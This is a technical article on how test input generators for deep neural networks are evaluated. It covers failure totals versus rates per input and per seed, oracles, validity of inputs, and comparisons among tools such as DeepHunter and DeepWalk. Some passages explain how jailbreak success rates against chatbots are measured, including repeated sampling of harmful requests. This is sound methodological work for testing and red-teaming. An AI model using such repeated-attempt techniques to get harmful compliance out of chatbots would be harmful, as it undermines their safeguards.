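# Measuring and comparing testing tools for deep neural networks: fault counts, time costs and diversity

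## How testing tools for neural networks work and how they are compared

A test input generator is a program that produces new inputs meant to make a neural network err. Engineers use these tools because a network that scores well on its standard test set can still fail on inputs only slightly different from those in the set, and because finding such failures by hand requires collecting and labelling a lot of extra data. Researchers have built dozens of generators since 2017. To show that one is better than another, they usually count the errors it finds, time the search, or measure how varied the errors are. There are several ways to do each of these, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two tools.

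Most of the published evidence comes from image classifiers, which take a picture, stored as a grid of pixel values, and return one label from a fixed list of classes. Three public collections of labelled pictures are common in this research. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, with one class for each of the ten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

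The classifier is a deep neural network, made up of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple function to the result and passes one number on. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the network makes few mistakes on them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that tells cars from faces, in which the first layers respond to edges and colours and the last ones to noses, wheels and headlights. The final layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

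Nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand, so a tester cannot read through them to find a mistake. Ordinary measures of test thoroughness, such as code coverage, do not help much either. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than a tenth of the neurons. In their best-known example of an error that such measures can miss, a driving network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

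### The testing loop

A tool normally starts from seeds, which are existing inputs, usually with known labels. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, break the work of a typical tool into six steps, which it repeats until it has used up a budget of time or inputs:

1. Choose a set of seeds from the available data.
2. Decide which seed to work on next.
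3. Alter the seed to make a new input.
4. Run the network on the new input and record the output, and sometimes the activity of the neurons as well.
5. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether the output is wrong.
6. Keep the new input as a seed for later rounds, or discard it.

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 4 that the network labels correctly. The tool tilts it by a few degrees, and the network still returns 4. But the tilted digit activates neurons that no earlier input did, so the tool puts it back in the pool. Some rounds later, the tool darkens the tilted digit and the network returns 9. The oracle marks this as an error, and the tool adds one to its count.

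Tools differ a good deal in steps 2 and 6. DeepHunter, a widely used tool, favours seeds that it has altered less often, but gives the others a minimum chance of selection. TensorFuzz keeps a new input only if the neuron activity it causes is far enough from that of the nearest input already in the pool. Some tools keep no new inputs. Whether a tool keeps them affects the final error count, because reusing them can produce many closely related errors from one original picture.

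### Two ways to decide that an answer is wrong

The fifth step is difficult because a person can't label the thousands of pictures that a tool may produce in an hour. The tool therefore needs an automatic rule, and two such rules come from ordinary software testing.

Some testing tools assume that a small alteration to an input should not change its label. A slightly darker image of a 4 is still a 4, so if the network now labels it 9, it has made an error. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for the new input, only how it should relate to the output for the old one. When the output is a continuous number, such as a steering angle, the rule needs a tolerance. DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, accepts a steering error on the altered image up to some multiple, chosen by the tester, of the error on the original images.

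Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that tools relying on this rule assume a slight change to an input does not alter the correct answer. But closing the top of a handwritten 4 turns it into a 9, and a network that then answers 9 is right, although the oracle records an error.

Papers also differ in what they compare the new output with. Some use the seed's true label, and others use the network's output for the seed. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) does the latter and states that the resulting count measures the stability of the network's decisions rather than their correctness. Under this rule, if the network misclassifies a seed but classifies an altered version correctly, the altered version counts as a failure. Starting only from seeds that the network classifies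 correctly removes this problem, because the network's output for each seed then matches the true label. Mzoughi and colleagues do this, and so does *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The other oracle doesn't require labels. It compares two or more networks trained for the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error, a technique called differential testing. Pei and colleagues explain it with a picture of a red car that two networks, trained separately on different data, both label as a car. Their tool alters the pixels to raise the first network's score for "car" and lower the second's until the two networks label the picture differently. It chooses how to alter the pixels by computing the gradient, which measures how much each output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust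 a network's weights instead of the picture.

When two networks disagree about a picture that has one right label, at least one of them is wrong, but the oracle does not show which. It also misses every error that the networks share, and there may be many if they learned from similar data. However, it still works when altering the picture should change the answer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) used it on driving scenes for that reason in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*. Their tool could bend the road, which might well change the correct steering angle, so they required three networks to agree on the new one.

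Counts from the second oracle depend on the comparison networks as well as the network under test, so comparing them with counts from the first oracle makes little sense.

### The main kinds of tool

The simplest tools work directly on pixels. They add noise, change the brightness, blur the picture or rotate it, usually within limits meant to keep the content recognisable. Some make these changes at random, and others use the gradient to select them. *DeepFault* (2019) introduces a tool that first looks for suspicious neurons. It compares how active each neuron is when the network is right and when it is wrong, using scoring formulas that programmers developed for locating bugs in ordinary code. It then alters pictures to increase the activity of the most suspicious neurons.

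Coverage-guided fuzzing steers the loop and does not itself define how to alter a picture. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of mutated inputs, and coverage measures how much of the network the tests have exercised. The original measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test suite activates above a threshold. Coverage-guided tools prioritize inputs that raise coverage, on the theory that unexplored parts of the network contain undiscovered errors. *DeepHunter* (2018) is the standard example. The tool in *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019) divides a picture into regions, treats the choice of region and alteration as a sequence of moves, and searches for the moves expected to increase coverage the most.

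Generative tools train a model on existing pictures before making test pictures. One common design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains a generator that makes pictures against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN trains such a generator to produce a disturbance that makes the classifier misclassify a given picture when added to it. After training, the generator needs only one pass per picture. Another design, the variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. SinVAD searches over these lists instead of over pixels.

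DeepWalk, the tool of Yuan and colleagues, uses a GAN that keeps the classes apart. It finds the latent vector that reproduces a given seed image and then moves away from it in steps. This can turn a standing dog into one lying down, which brightness filters and rotations cannot do. However, DeepWalk requires training the GAN first, and the quality of every test image depends on how well that training went.

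These families overlap. DeepHunter alters pixels and is also a coverage-guided fuzzer, and DeepWalk uses coverage to choose its steps. The usual division between white-box tools, which use information from inside the network, and black-box tools, which use only its outputs, is not clear-cut either. Mzoughi and colleagues list DeepHunter as white-box because it reads neuron activity. Guo and colleagues list it as black-box because it uses coverage to decide which seeds to keep, not how to alter them.

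### Failures and faults

When a program crashes on an input, the crash is the failure and the mistaken line of code is the fault. One fault can cause many failures. Neural networks have no mistaken line of code, but the distinction still applies. A failing input is a generated input for which the network's output is wrong according to the oracle. A fault is the weakness in the network that makes it fail on that input.

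Yuan and colleagues give a small example in which failing inputs can far outnumber faults. A network receives two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is above 0.5. If nearly all the training examples have x below 0.5, the network may learn to use only y, because y alone determines the right answer in those examples. A network that ignores x entirely gives the wrong answer whenever x is above 0.5, which is half of all possible inputs. A tool could collect a million failing inputs from this network, all caused by the same fault.

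Testers of ordinary software try to find as many distinct faults as they can, not to cause as many crashes as possible. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that testers of neural networks should do the same, and that comparing misprediction rates is misleading because many inputs fail for the same reason. *CAFD* (2026) calls such comparisons "highly misleading", which suggests that practice had not changed much since 2021. Both papers estimate the number of faults by clustering similar failing inputs.

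Papers disagree about whether every failing input points to a fault. The 2021 paper says that a misprediction implies one. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says that it need not, since no trained network classifies everything correctly and some errors merely reflect an accuracy below 100%. I doubt that any measurement can settle this, because the answer depends on what one calls a fault. For comparing tools, it is enough that the number of failing inputs is not the number of faults, which nobody in this literature seems to dispute.

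The terms used in papers on testing tools often obscure the difference between failing inputs and the faults that cause them. Yuan and colleagues state that different error-triggering inputs can share a root cause, but they report their counts of such inputs as "disclosed DNN faults". *DeepFault* uses "fault" to refer to neurons. *DeepHunter* uses the term "defects", and the "defect detection rate" of Mzoughi and colleagues is a share of seeds. Guo and colleagues found the count or share of failing inputs reported as erroneous behaviours, errors, adversary rate and attack success rate. A claim that a tool "found 20,000 faults" is therefore hard to interpret without checking what was counted.

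### What studies report

The survey by Guo and colleagues is the best available source on which measures researchers use. It covers 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, published between October 2017 and April 2025. For the papers that propose or examine generators, it counts how many use each evaluation measure. One paper can appear in several rows.

| What the study reports about a generator | Number of studies |
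|---|---|
| Number or share of (error-revealing) inputs generated | 36 |
| Coverage reached or gained | 29 |
| Validity of the inputs, checked automatically | 18 |
| Validity of the inputs, checked by people | 18 |
| Average time or number of iterations to generate inputs | 11 |
| Diversity of the errors | 9 |
| Number of seeds that led to an error | 3 |
| Number of inputs generated within a fixed time | 3 |

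Four times as many studies count failing inputs as measure how varied the errors are, and only three count the seeds that produced the failing inputs. The first row combines totals and shares, so it does not show how many studies reported a share and how many reported only a total. The brackets around "error-revealing" are the survey's own. The second row probably overstates how popular coverage is in the wider field, because the survey selected papers that dealt with coverage.

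The survey also shows that the evidence is narrow, so a ranking of tools that holds across these papers mostly reflects how they perform on small images. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST, 48 used CIFAR-10 and 25 used ImageNet. LeNet, a small network for reading digits, appears in 50. Speech, text and tabular data are comparatively rare, as are networks that learn by trial and error.

### Two comparisons

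Many of the figures on how these measures work in practice come from two studies. The studies use different methods and test different sets of tools, but one tool, DeepHunter, appears in both.

Mzoughi and colleagues compared four tools built by other people: DeepHunter and DeepFault, which alter pixels, and AdvGAN and SinVAD, which use generative models. They ran each tool on LeNet-5 with MNIST, VGG16 with CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 with ImageNet, which they rank as low, medium and high in complexity. From each test set they drew ten non-overlapping groups of 100 images that the network classified correctly, and they treated each group as a separate experiment. They recorded the share of seed images that led to an error, the share of generated inputs that failed, the visual distance from the original, the size of the alterations and the running time per image.

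Several design choices affect how far the results generalize. Each tool generated as many inputs as its method called for, so the number of inputs and the running time could differ between tools. All ran with default settings. DeepHunter can use any of six coverage measures and DeepFault any of three suspicion formulas, and the results are averaged over all of them, so they describe a typical configuration rather than the best one. Running time was measured on only ten seeds. The tools also had to be modified for the larger ImageNet pictures, which did not work for SinVAD because its generative model could not handle the resolution. The results still include SinVAD's ImageNet figures, which need to be treated separately.

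In the DeepWalk study, Yuan and colleagues compared their own tool with DeepHunter, TensorFuzz, DeepSmartFuzzer and DeepTest. They used five network designs, each with a CIFAR-10 version and an ImageNet version, for a total of ten networks. Every tool had a fixed time of four hours on each CIFAR-10 network and six on each ImageNet network, although DeepTest stopped early because it discards seeds as it goes and ran out. The seeds were all of the training images, 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for a version of ImageNet reduced to 100 classes. They counted failing inputs under each of three coverage measures, excluding images with impossible pixel values.

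All the tools started from the same images, but DeepWalk first needed a generative model, which took two hours to train for CIFAR-10 and a day for ImageNet. The four and six hours do not include this training. The researchers also set the limits on how far the rival tools could alter a picture. For DeepHunter they kept the default, which restricts either the number of changed pixels to 2% of the image or the size of the change to a fifth of the full range. For DeepTest they chose a threshold they describe as large. A looser limit lets through more failing inputs and more ruined pictures. The main comparison excluded two earlier generative tools because they produced only meaningless blocks of colour on these two datasets, which left DeepWalk as the only generative tool.

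The study still has value because it is unusually explicit about its settings, and a common time limit is a reasonable way to compare tools. But its authors had built one of the five tools it compared, whereas the other study's authors had built none.

A third way to set the budget is to fix the number of inputs. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* gives each tool 100 correctly classified seeds, has it generate 10,000 inputs from each, a million in all, and averages the results over ten runs. This removes the advantage, possibly a large one, that a fast tool has under a fixed time limit.

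### An invented example

Studies rarely report every measure for the same run, so the following example uses invented tools and numbers to show how the measures relate. Two tools test a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. Each tool gets the same 100 seeds and one hour.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Failing inputs | 2,000 | 300 |
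| Seeds with at least one failing input | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong labels given to the failing inputs | 1,800 "8" and 200 "3" | 30 for each of the ten digits |
| Share of failing inputs that are valid | 25% | 90% |
| Clusters of similar failing inputs | 3 | 25 |
| Training before the test | none | 2 hours |

Tool A resembles a fast fuzzer that alters pixels, and Tool B resembles a slower tool built on a generative model. For both tools, the network's predictions on the inputs that do not fail are spread evenly over the ten digits. An input is valid if it still belongs to the domain the network is meant to handle, which here means that it is a recognisable digit. Three quarters of Tool A's failing inputs are not valid. The clusters are used as a proxy for faults, on the assumption that similar failing inputs share a cause. Tool B needs two hours of training before its hour of testing, so it takes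 three hours in total to produce its 300 failing inputs.

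## Counting failing inputs: totals, rates per generated input and rates per seed

Suppose a tool generates G inputs from S seeds, and F of those inputs fail. The F failing inputs come from D different seeds, which this section calls defeated seeds. The table shows three measures calculated from these four numbers for the two invented tools described above.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Tool A | Tool B |
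|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of failing inputs | F | How many failing inputs does the tester end up with? | 2,000 | 300 |
| Failure rate per input | F / G | How likely is a generated input to fail? | 2,000 / 10,000 = 20% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Failure rate per seed | D / S | For what share of the seeds did the tool find a failure? | 20 / 100 = 20% | 60 / 100 = 60% |

Tool A has the higher total, but Tool B has the higher rate per generated input and per seed. A leads on the total only because it generated ten times as many inputs, a smaller share of which failed. The total and the rate per input can rank two tools differently only when the tools generate different numbers of inputs, as they usually do under a fixed time limit, because dividing both totals by the same G would preserve their order.

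The two rates are equal when the tool generates one input per seed. G then equals S, and each failing input comes from a different seed, so F equals D. With more inputs per seed, the rates usually differ. If every seed gets the same number of inputs, n, the rate per input cannot exceed the rate per seed. Each defeated seed produces at most n failing inputs, so F is at most n × D. Dividing both sides by G, which equals n × S, gives F/G ≤ D/S.

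Tool A's failure rate per generated input equals its rate per seed, even though it made many inputs per seed. If it spread its inputs evenly, each seed got 100, so the 2,000 failures must include every input from the 20 defeated seeds. Tool B made ten inputs per seed, and on average five of them failed for each defeated seed.

### Both rates for four image-testing tools

Mzoughi and colleagues report both rates for every tool they ran.

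| Tool | MNIST, per seed | MNIST, per input | CIFAR-10, per seed | CIFAR-10, per input | ImageNet, per seed | ImageNet, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 72.04% | 5.97% | 34.0% | 2.27% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 52.3% | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |

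SinVAD's perfect scores on ImageNet come from unusable pictures, some of them plain black. DeepFault and AdvGAN each have equal rates per generated input and per seed on every dataset. This is expected for AdvGAN, which makes one altered picture per seed, and DeepFault seems to have done the same.

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72.04% of the seeds, but only one in 17 of the pictures it generated failed. Mzoughi and colleagues take the low rate per input as a sign that DeepHunter's small alterations may be less effective on richer pictures. The rate per seed does not fit that explanation well, since it was almost the same on MNIST. DeepHunter generated about 17 pictures for each failure on CIFAR-10, compared with fewer than three on MNIST. The extra pictures took more computing time but did not reduce the share of seeds for which it found a failure.

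The choice of rate also changes the ranking of the tools. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter has a higher rate than SinVAD per seed (72% to 52%) but a much lower one per generated input (6% to 80%). On ImageNet, DeepHunter's rate is slightly higher than AdvGAN's per seed and much lower per generated input.

SinVAD's failure rate on CIFAR-10 is higher per input than per seed, which is impossible if every seed gets the same number of inputs. Either the two rates were calculated from different sets of inputs, or SinVAD generated many more inputs from the seeds that yielded failures. In the second case, about half of the seeds supplied at least 80% of the inputs, so a seed that yielded failures had, on average, at least 3.7 times as many inputs as one that didn't. The study's results table gives neither F nor G, so a reader cannot check this or work out the totals.

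### A competition with a different winner on each measure

The results of one competition show how totals compare with rates. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes four tools that tested a chatbot for car manuals. Each test was a driver's question, and it failed if the chatbot left out a safety warning that the manual gives on that subject. Each tool had two hours per run and ran on two versions of the chatbot, with two manuals and two underlying language models.

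CRISP found the most failures of the four tools, 898, but only about 28% of its questions failed, the lowest rate per input. Exida had the highest, 57%. ATLAS got the chatbot to omit the largest share of the manual's warnings, 54%, against 38% for CRISP and about 36% for Exida. This share is much like a rate per seed, with warnings in place of seeds, because each warning counts once however many questions expose its omission.

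Sorokin and colleagues left the total number of failures out of the final score because they saw no objective way to put it on a common scale with the other measures. They averaged the failure rate per input, the share of warnings missed and a measure of variety. ATLAS came first. CRISP found the most failures but came last, below a baseline that asked a language model for questions about randomly chosen warnings.

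### One name, several formulas

A reader cannot tell from a measure's name which formula a paper uses. Mzoughi and colleagues use "defect detection rate" for the rate per seed and "attack success rate" for the rate per input. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, treat the two names as interchangeable and compute both as one minus the network's accuracy on a suite of altered images. Each suite contains one altered version of each of 100 images, so the rates per seed and per input are equal.

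This number still differs slightly from the rate per seed of Mzoughi and colleagues, who start only from images that the network classifies correctly. Harel-Canada and colleagues pick images at random in equal numbers from each class, and their formula does not subtract the images that the network already misclassified. A network with 90% accuracy would therefore have a "defect detection rate" of 10% on the unaltered images.

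They also apply the formula to driving networks, which output a steering angle rather than a class, by dividing the range of angles into 25 two-degree intervals and treating each interval as a class. A shift of 0.1 degrees can then count as a defect if it crosses a boundary, while a shift of 1.9 degrees within one interval does not.

"Fault detection rate" sounds like the same thing again, but Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, use it for a measure of a different kind. Their tool does not generate inputs. It selects a small set from a large unlabelled collection, so that people need to label only that set. They group all the failing inputs in the collection into clusters, treat each cluster as one fault, and compute

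fault detection rate = clusters found by the selected set / min(size of the set, clusters in the whole collection).

The denominator is the smaller of the set's size and the number of clusters, because a set of three inputs cannot reveal more than three faults. If the collection contains four clusters and a set of ten inputs covers all four, the rate is 4 / min(10, 4) = 100%. If a set of three inputs contains only two failures, both from the same cluster, the rate is 1 / min(3, 4) = 33%, although two thirds of its inputs fail. A rate of 100% means that the set covers as many clusters as its size and the collection allow, which may be fewer than the number of faults in the network.

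In research on language models, "attack success rate" usually corresponds to the rate per seed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term suggests a share of attacks, but the published figures are shares of goals. A goal is a harmful request that the chatbot should refuse, and one goal may get hundreds of attempts. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and release code that doesn't compute it.

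Other papers use the same formulas under different names. The rate per input is called the "cumulative failure rate" in *XMutant* (2025). The rate per seed is called "seed coverage" in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, "failure-inducing seed rate" in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, and "seed queue utilization" in *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026). To compare figures from two papers, a reader has to find the numerator and denominator in each.

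### Copies of one failure

Totals and rates per input have a more serious weakness: near-copies of a failing input raise both, even though the tester learns nothing new about the network from them. Suppose a tester copies one of Tool B's 300 failing digits 1,000 times, adding noise too faint to see and too weak to change the network's wrong answer. Tool B now has 1,300 failing inputs out of 2,000, and its rate per input has risen from 30% to 65%. With 10,000 copies, it has 10,300 failing inputs and a rate of about 94%, well ahead of Tool A on both measures.

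A testing tool can inflate its failure count unintentionally. BayesWarp, the tool in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, alters a seed picture in small steps and records a failure at every step where the network's answer differs from its answer for the seed. It continues after the first failure, so each further step that stays outside the original class adds one to the count, even though the steps may differ only slightly. With a budget of 10,000 alterations per seed, a single seed can produce a long run of such failures.

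The paper's results suggest that extra failures can come from the same seeds. Two versions of BayesWarp differ only in how they choose the part of the picture to alter. On LeNet-5, one version found 2,552 failures, with at least one failure from 34% of the seeds. The other found 3,656 failures, 43% more, but from only 33% of the seeds.

Tests of agents that learn by trial and error have a similar problem. *DreamTest* (2026) covers agents that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright or drive around a track. Search tools for such agents often start from failures recorded during training and may reproduce them, so raw counts "conflate failure discovery with rediscovery". The paper therefore counts a failure only if its starting configuration differs from every recorded failing configuration when each coordinate is rounded to four decimal places.

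This rule removes exact repeats but keeps inputs that differ only in the third decimal place. *DreamTest* handles these near-copies by also grouping failures by how the agent behaved. The car-manual competition discarded any question whose similarity to an earlier one, computed by a language model, exceeded 0.95. Any such filter needs a threshold, and the total depends on it. Sorokin and colleagues say they chose theirs based only on preliminary experiments.

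### What the rate per seed gains and loses

This kind of copying doesn't change the rate per seed. Tool B finds at least one failing input for 60 of its 100 seeds, whether it has 300 failing inputs in total or 10,300. But a tool can raise its rate per seed by making more attempts on each seed.

If each attempt on a seed has probability p of producing a failing input, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 6%, close to DeepHunter's rate per input on CIFAR-10, one attempt per seed produces a failing input for 6% of the seeds, 20 attempts for 71% and 100 attempts for 99.8%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and some seeds are harder than others, but repeated attempts alone could explain how DeepHunter's failure rate can be 6% per input and 72% per seed.

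Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticise Huang and colleagues' comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The reported success rates were 89% for the first method, which had 392 answers per request to choose from, and 31% for the second, which had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates measure different things and do not show that the first method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

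In their own experiment, they sent each unaltered request to one chatbot 50 times, at a setting that made its answers highly random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, and 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods, each with about 50 attempts. The judges of success were not identical, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. But the number of attempts alone could explain most of the best method's apparent advantage.

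An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so the K attempts on a seed have to be K different alterations of it. A rate per seed still means little unless the paper also gives the number of attempts per seed.

Two tools can also have the same failure rate per input and the same number of attempts, but very different rates per seed. Suppose both make 20 attempts per seed, and 10% of their inputs cause the network to fail. If each of the first tool's attempts has a 10% chance of causing a failure, whatever the seed, it finds a failure for about 88% of the seeds. If the second tool's attempts always cause a failure for one seed in ten and never for the others, it finds failures for only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they made a chatbot's answers more random. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except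 at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose because the successes were spread over more requests.

All three measures also inherit the oracle's mistakes. If α is the true failure rate, an imperfect judge reports on average

(share of real failures it catches) × α + (share of correct answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

The judge's errors can produce different measured failure rates for two chatbots that both fail half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first chatbot's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its correct answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second chatbot's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its correct answers, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The same can happen with two testing tools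 if the judge misjudges one tool's inputs more often than the other's.

A low rate per seed may mean that the network withstood the attempts or that the tool made few attempts on many of the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which seed to alter next, using all correctly classified test images from four datasets as seeds. The rule from TensorFuzz led to failures for only 7% of the seeds, DeepHunter's for 65%, and a new rule that spreads the attempts more evenly for 78%. They attribute the low figures to the older rules repeatedly choosing from a small group of seeds. The choice of rule doesn't change how robust the network is, so a rate per seed is informative about the network only if every seed got a fair number of attempts. Vekariya and colleagues treat the measure as a diagnostic rather than a goal.

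The rate per seed ignores copies, but it also ignores real differences between failures from the same seed. A network might read a handwritten 4 as a 9 when it is darker, as a 1 when it is thinner and as a 7 when it is tilted. These may well be three separate weaknesses, but the seed counts only once. A high rate per seed also doesn't mean that a tool has found many faults. If a network fails on all dark pictures, a tool that darkens every seed scores 100% by finding a single fault.

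### Current practice

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, from June 2026, is a fair example of how recent papers combine these measures. It introduces a tool called LATTE, which compresses a seed into a short code and moves the code part of the way towards that of a picture from another class. The evaluation uses six measures:

- failure count, which is the total F;
- seed coverage, which is the rate per seed;
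- the time needed to generate and run a fixed number of inputs;
- the number of different wrong labels found per seed;
- the number of different pairs of conflicting labels, when the oracle compares two networks;
- semantic drift, a computed distance between a generated picture and its seed.

The table gives the first two for one network per dataset, with SinVAD and another generative tool, Mimicry, for comparison.

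| Network and dataset | SinVAD: failures, seeds | Mimicry: failures, seeds | LATTE: failures, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 322, 32% | 2,451, 99% | 2,982, 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684, 43% | 4,287, 98% | 5,513, 100% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 942, 44% | 5,614, 98% | 6,137, 100% |

Seed coverage separates SinVAD from the other two tools but barely distinguishes Mimicry from LATTE. The paper acknowledges that the measure "quickly saturates" with so many attempts per seed, so it uses seed coverage only to confirm that the failures don't all come from a few seeds. For the finer comparison, it relies on the failure count and the variety of labels. BayesWarp reached the same ceiling, with every version finding a failure from every seed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Seed coverage is therefore least informative for the strongest tools, and papers fall back on the failure count, even though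 copying inflates it more than seed coverage.

The failure counts are also hard to interpret because the number of generated inputs is unclear. The budget mentioned earlier may not be a million inputs, because the paper's description of it ends with a "total of 10,000 test cases". LATTE's 2,982 failures on LeNet-4 could be 0.3% of a million inputs or 30% of 10,000. In the experiment that compares two networks, each tool produced exactly 10,000 inputs per dataset, so LATTE's 2,756 failures on MNIST are a rate of about 28%.

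Rates per seed are also hard to compare between papers. SinVAD found failing inputs for 89% of the seeds in the study by Mzoughi and colleagues and for 29% in the LATTE paper. Both studies tested LeNet-5 on MNIST with seeds that the network classified correctly. They used separately trained copies of the network and different budgets, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

### When a larger total is worth having

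Despite these problems, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes counting the failures triggered within a given budget as a standard approach. The count matters because a tester who plans to inspect failures or group them by cause needs many of them. A weakness that shows up in only one of 500 failing inputs will probably not appear among the first 50. A rate doesn't show how many failures were found. For example, two failures out of four inputs give a rate of 50%, but two failures are too few to be of much use to a tester.

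In practice, engineers most often use failing inputs for retraining, adding them to the training data with their correct labels. Vekariya and colleagues retrained their networks on the failures their fuzzer found. Accuracy on unseen fuzzed images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 points, and by 2.35 at worst.

This is good evidence that failing inputs are useful for training, but weaker evidence that more of them are better. The new test images came from the same fuzzing process as the training images, so part of the gain may come from the network having trained on the same kinds of blur, fog and brightness change. The experiment also compared coverage measures for guiding the fuzzer, not large and small sets of failures, and the choice of measure made little difference to the gain.

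Aghababaeyan and colleagues held the number of inputs fixed when they compared ways of choosing images for retraining. Their method selects varied images for which the network's predictions are uncertain, and it gave consistently better results than the alternatives. A large total is therefore most useful when the failures differ from one another. Retraining on a thousand noisy copies of one digit would probably improve the network little more than retraining on the first copy.

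## Whether a failing input is valid

A failing input shows that the network made a mistake only if the network should have been able to handle it and the oracle expected the right label. The input therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. It has the correct format. In an ordinary colour picture, for example, every pixel value lies between 0 and 255.
2. It belongs to the domain. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the domain's labels.
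3. It preserves the label, so a picture made from a 4 still shows a 4.

An input that breaks any of these conditions can produce a false failure. Suppose a tool brightens a handwritten 4 until some pixels have the value 400, and the network labels it 8. An ordinary image file can't store that pixel value. Or suppose the tool adds noise until no digit is visible. The network must still return one of its ten labels, and the oracle counts every label except 4 as an error, although none of the ten would be right. The earlier example of a 4 that turned into a 9 breaks the third condition.

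A corrected count includes only the failing inputs that are valid and preserve the label:

corrected count = failing inputs × share that are valid × share of the valid ones that preserve the label.

In the invented example, 500 (25%) of Tool A's 2,000 failing inputs are valid, as are 270 (90%) of Tool B's 300. Tool A found almost seven times as many failing inputs as Tool B, but fewer than twice as many valid ones. Counting only the valid failing inputs lowers Tool A's failure rate per input from 20% to 5%, and Tool B's from 30% to 27%.

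Counting only the valid inputs that keep their label can change the result again. Riccio and Tonella found that 99% of the valid handwritten digits from DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels, kept their label, compared with 58% of those from SinVAD. At these rates, Tool A would have 495 true failures and Tool B about 157.

These shares usually come from a sample, because checking 2,000 images by hand is tedious. If people check 100 of Tool A's failing inputs and find 25 valid, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way, so the number of valid failing inputs could be from about 330 to 670.

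The sample should also come from the failing inputs, not from everything the tool generated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated pictures have changed class and the network labels all 50 correctly. The oracle still expects the original labels, so it records 50 errors. If the network also mislabels 50 of the other 950, half of the recorded failures are false, even though 95% of the generated pictures kept their label. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses generative models to alter photographs, reports that only one of 300 altered ImageNet pictures lost its label. Those 300 were a random sample of all the generated pictures, so the share that kept their label could be lower among the failing ones.

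### Pixel values out of range

The format is the easiest condition to check, but some well-known tools don't enforce it. A neural network does not check its input, so it processes a pixel value of 400 like any other number. When Yuan and colleagues ran five tools on ImageNet pictures with only the tools' own validity checks, 77% of the images from DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer had out-of-range pixel values. The share was 54% for TensorFuzz, 41% for DeepTest and zero for their own tool, DeepWalk, whose generative model produces only in-range values.

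They then counted failing inputs before and after removing these images. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Every tool was guided by NLC, a coverage measure based on how each layer's outputs are distributed.

| Tool | All failing inputs | Failing inputs with correct format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 21,675 | 21,675 |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 19,196 | 10,196 |
| DeepHunter | 18,371 | 7,446 |
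| TensorFuzz | 2,726 | 1,879 |
| DeepTest | 2,172 | 1,007 |

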